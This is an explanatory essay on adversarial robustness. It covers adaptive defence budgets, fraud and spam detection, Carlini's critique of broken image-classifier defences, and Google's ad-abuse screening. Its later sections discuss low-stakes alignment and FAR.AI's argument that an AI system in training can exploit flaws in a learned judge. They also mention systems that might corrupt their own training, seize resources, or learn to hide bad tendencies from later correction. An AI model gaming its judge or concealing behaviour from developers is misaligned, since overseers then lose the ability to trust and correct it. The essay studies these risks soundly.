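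Suppose route A earns the attacker 60 and route B earns 40, and the defender has a budget of 100. The best fixed defence puts 60 on A and 40 on B, so the attacker earns 1 for each unit he spends on either route. A defender who doesn't know what the routes are worth starts with an even split. The cautious defender multiplies a route's weight by 1.25 after each attack on it, and the hasty one multiplies it by 10.

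| Situation | Budget on A | Budget on B | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Cautious, after one attack on A | 56 | 44 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Cautious, after two attacks on A | 61 | 39 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Hasty, after one attack on A | 91 | 9 | 0.66 | 4.40 |

After two attacks, the cautious defender has almost found the best division without knowing what either route is worth, while the hasty defender has left B nearly unprotected. Barth and colleagues proved that, if the defender adjusts at a suitable rate, the attacker's average profit approaches what he would earn against the best fixed defence that a defender with complete knowledge of the system could choose.

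The theorem requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget freely and see past attacks. The defender in the model also learns about each attack before the next one, but a bank may wait weeks for a customer to complain. The guarantee is only relative to the best fixed defence, so if that defence would still lose a lot of money, the reactive one may lose as much.

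### Low and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long time matters. Repair is enough in such situations because, although the system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, its developers can retrain it before anything irreversibly bad happens. He treats handling catastrophes, where repair isn't enough, as a separate problem.

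His formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the system can learn from any one of them, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want, to be at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose ρ is €100 and k is 10, and ignore the constant. After a million decisions, the limit on the total shortfall is €1 million, or €1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is €10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall it allows per decision falls. If a single decision could cost €1 billion, the limit after a million decisions would be €10 million per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

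The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining. The fraud ring in the earlier example made 1,200 payments of €90 each before the bank was likely to learn the pattern. These would cost €108,000, which a large bank can afford. Late labels raise k, so they bring a system closer to high stakes even if each decision is small.

The hopeful argument doesn't extend to high-stakes systems, because search and card fraud provide almost no evidence about them. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in a million decisions. A bank that used it on 160,000 payments a day would have one such mistake about every six days and hardly notice. If each mistake destroyed a chemical plant, the same error rate would be unacceptable, and the operator couldn't learn the right rule by waiting for more examples. A system that could quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources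 would also be high-stakes, since its developers might lose the ability to retrain it.

Mistakes in low-stakes decisions can be repaired, but only if someone recognises them, and many small decisions can still do great harm together. Christiano imagines a world in which safeguards slow every large change, but AI systems cause a thousand small changes that people can't understand, so the situation could get much worse without any single shock. Recommendations could cause harm in a similar way. A person who follows one poor recommendation, such as one that someone planted for a research agent to repeat, loses little and may never find out why it was poor. If millions of people do the same, the total harm could be large, yet nobody would have much reason to complain.

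### Finding failures before adversaries do

When a failure would do too much harm to learn from afterward, the defender has to find the weakness before an attacker does. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, describes two kinds of arms race. In a reactive arms race, an adversary studies the system and attacks it, and the defender studies the attack and responds. In a proactive one, the defender models the adversary, simulates possible attacks, measures the damage, and fixes the weaknesses that matter before releasing the system.

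Their example of the reactive kind is image spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in images, which text filters couldn't read. Defenders responded by recognising known spam images and using software to read the text in them. Spammers then added random noise, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, though spammers kept inventing other tricks.

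Simulating changes in wording, as the RAD method does, would not have prepared a filter for pictures. A defender who can also react will therefore usually do better than one who relies on simulation alone.

A simulated attack also needs an assumption about what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli distinguish an attacker who knows everything about the system from one who knows only some of it, such as the features it uses. Testing against the first kind estimates the worst case. Giving a simulated fraudster information that a real one lacks is useful because, if a less informed attacker fails, the defender can't tell whether the defence is good or the attacker just didn't know enough.

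Research on image classifiers shows that a defence can seem strong because the attack used to test it was faulty. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. An attacker can use the same mathematics in reverse, adjusting an image's pixels to increase the errors. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini examined a defence published at a leading security conference. The classifier classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

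Other defences have failed in similar ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that some only make the gradients hard for an attacker to follow, and described attacks that got around seven of the nine defences it examined from one major conference. Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on the problem of small changes to images, but says that the best defences hardly improved in the four years after 2020. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even this simple problem largely unsolved and argue that safeguards for language models are harder still to define, build and test.

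Carlini concedes that the image problem may be unusually hard, because the attacker has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. Fraudsters don't have that kind of access. When errors do little harm, it is reasonable to concentrate on the attacks people actually use.

Worst-case tests are useful for high-stakes systems even if no adversary exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an adversary can often reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, so good average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini adds that if someone trying hard can't make a system fail, chance is unlikely to. His argument holds only if the tester searches well, which his own example shows is difficult.

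A bank could use the same principle without gradients. Before releasing a new detector, it could show the rules to testers, give them test cards, and pay them for every fraudulent purchase they get through. If the detector resists only testers who haven't seen the rules, the bank knows how much it relies on secrecy.

### How abuse-detection teams work

Companies that run abuse detectors combine proactive tests with quick reactions. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google screened advertisements for counterfeit goods, phishing and other abuse. For the hardest kinds of abuse, one general model first filtered out clearly harmless advertisements, and specialised models examined the rest. Google automatically blocked or allowed an advertisement if the models were confident, and experts could review the uncertain cases.

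Google released a retrained model only if it passed tests of precision and recall on examples kept out of the training data. After release, engineers watched for sudden changes in the model's inputs, scores and decisions. Engineers can detect a problem from these changes before true labels arrive, but they can't tell from them whether an adversary caused it.

A classifier's test results depend on which examples it is tested on. Suppose a fraud ring makes 100 similar payments in March, and a bank trains its classifier on a random 80% of March's payments. The other 20% will contain about 20 of the ring's payments, so testing on them will make the classifier look good at catching fraud. A test on April's payments is harder and more realistic, because some of April's fraudsters will be new or will have changed their methods.

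Examples of old attacks are also worth keeping because adversaries may return to them, as the simulated spammers of Dalvi and colleagues did. When an expert labelled an advertisement, Google saved a copy of its features because the advertiser might change the page later. A defender can test each new model on a collection of old attacks to see whether an improvement against current abuse has reopened an old weakness.

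Human reviewers can look for abuse that the models miss, but only if they spend some of their time on cases with low scores. Suppose models give high scores to 1,000 of a million advertisements, and experts have time to review 1,000. If they reviewed all the high-scoring ones, they might find 800 bad ones. If they instead reviewed 500 high-scoring and 500 low-scoring ones, they might find 400 bad ones in the first group and one in the second. Finding one in 500 suggests that about 2,000 of the 999,000 low-scoring advertisements are bad, compared with about 800 of the high-scoring ones. This estimate is very rough, but the experts couldn't make it without reviewing some low-scoring advertisements.

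Sculley and colleagues sampled in a similar way, taking some advertisements from every range of scores and favoring those that many people would see. They also sampled new advertisements and ones Google had recently blocked. Experts can still label a blocked advertisement by inspecting it, unlike a blocked payment. The method increased the effective impact of the experts' work by 50% compared with taking separate samples for each purpose.

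When experts discovered a new kind of attack, they could write a rule against it and deploy it within minutes. Such rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, but they shortened the most profitable part of an attacker's cycle. Google removed rules that stopped working. It also had senior experts recheck a sample of the other reviewers' labels, since a model trained on wrong labels would repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

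The paper doesn't report how much abuse still got through, and its authors disguised some of the accuracy figures to protect sensitive data. It is good evidence of how a large company organised its defence, but weaker evidence of how well the defence worked.

Facebook's experience with spam also shows why testing one classifier can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include David Freeman of Meta, note that most research papers describe a single model that reads a post, blocks or allows it, and immediately shows the author the result. In what they call an invisible system, a user may not know whether, when or why the system acted. The feedback may come late or depend on other systems. An attack that easily beats the model in a laboratory can be much harder to carry out against the whole system.

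But extra layers add less protection when the same disguise fools several of them. Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Layers can also depend on each other. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attack on the learned model that Gmail uses to identify the file types of attachments could weaken or bypass its whole malware detection system. A defender therefore needs to test the layers together as well as separately.

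### Does advanced AI need judges that can't be fooled?

In search and fraud, the adversary is a person outside the system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an AI system could play a similar role during its own training. People can't rate everything an AI system does, so developers often train a second model to predict their ratings, then train the main system to get high scores from that model. If the second model gives high scores to some bad answers, training rewards the main system for producing them, whether or not the main system intends to deceive.

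The problem resembles search spam, with the judge in place of the ranking function. But a spammer has to wait for a search engine to crawl a page, while a system in training can receive a numerical score for every attempt.

FAR.AI doubts that more capable models will stop having such flaws. Its researchers trained a program to play against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had used. They chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, but their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later version of their program won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, though KataGo needs only about 2,000 to be strongly superhuman. Great skill therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, but it is easier to find weaknesses in a fixed opponent than in one that keeps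 learning.

This is the basis of the main reply to FAR.AI. Developers can keep collecting human ratings during training. When the main system exploits a flaw in the judge, people rate the resulting bad answers poorly, and developers use those ratings to retrain the judge. The judge only has to be right about the kinds of answers the main system currently gives. Developers can also penalise the system for moving too far from its original behaviour, which gives people more time to correct the judge. On this view, a judge that is easy to fool mainly makes training less efficient, because people have to provide more ratings.

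The loss of efficiency depends on whether correcting one flaw also corrects similar ones. Suppose 20 tricks can each fool the judge, alone or in any combination. People need only 20 corrections if correcting a trick once protects the judge against every combination that includes it, but 1,048,575 if they have to correct each combination separately. In the second case, training could cost so much that developers would be tempted to collect too few ratings. Supporters of the reply point out that larger models have generally needed fewer examples to learn what people want, and they expect companies to keep reducing that number because ratings cost money.

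The reply also assumes that people can recognise a bad answer. A person can easily spot a gibberish paragraph, but may not notice a subtle flaw in a long computer program. If the main system learns to produce flawed work that both the judge and the human raters approve, more ratings will only reinforce the mistake. Developers hope to solve this by giving the raters AI assistants, but FAR.AI objects that the assistants may have flaws too.

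The two sides also disagree about how much harm a temporary mistake does. Those who make the reply treat training as low-stakes, because they expect a system that has exploited its judge to be less useful, which its developers would notice and fix. Critics worry that even a short period of rewarding bad behaviour could create a lasting tendency, and that later corrections might teach the system to hide that tendency instead of removing it. This worry doesn't apply to a fraud classifier, because it can't plan around its next update.

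Some also question whether an advanced system would look for flaws in its own judgement. Suppose developers train a system to make diamonds, but it would wrongly count an easily made fake, which it has never seen, as a diamond. If it searches all possible plans for the one that scores highest, it may well find the fake. If it has learned to use methods that produced real diamonds before, it has no particular reason to look for one. Whether the flaw is likely to matter therefore depends on how developers build and train the system.

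In 2023, FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. It would count the problem as solved even if adversaries could still trick a system into bad trades, as long as nobody could practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe. This standard is close to the robustness that card payments have, but it adds a guarantee against rare disasters, which card fraud detection never had to prevent.

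FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about methods that would keep an AI system safe even if its judge has flaws. For example, developers can train a system to imitate people, which gives it little incentive to exploit a judge, though it may then do no better than people. They can also use a judge only as a final check, not in training, but repeated use weakens the check. If it wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, and developers make 20 independent attempts without fixing the underlying problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one unsafe version passes.

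Carlini similarly advises choosing a problem that doesn't require solving adversarial examples first. Card networks did this with the chip. An equivalent is harder to find for a system that writes software or gives advice, because no simple code can confirm that its work is good. Developers can still limit what such a system may do without approval and back up anything it can change, so that they can repair more of its mistakes.
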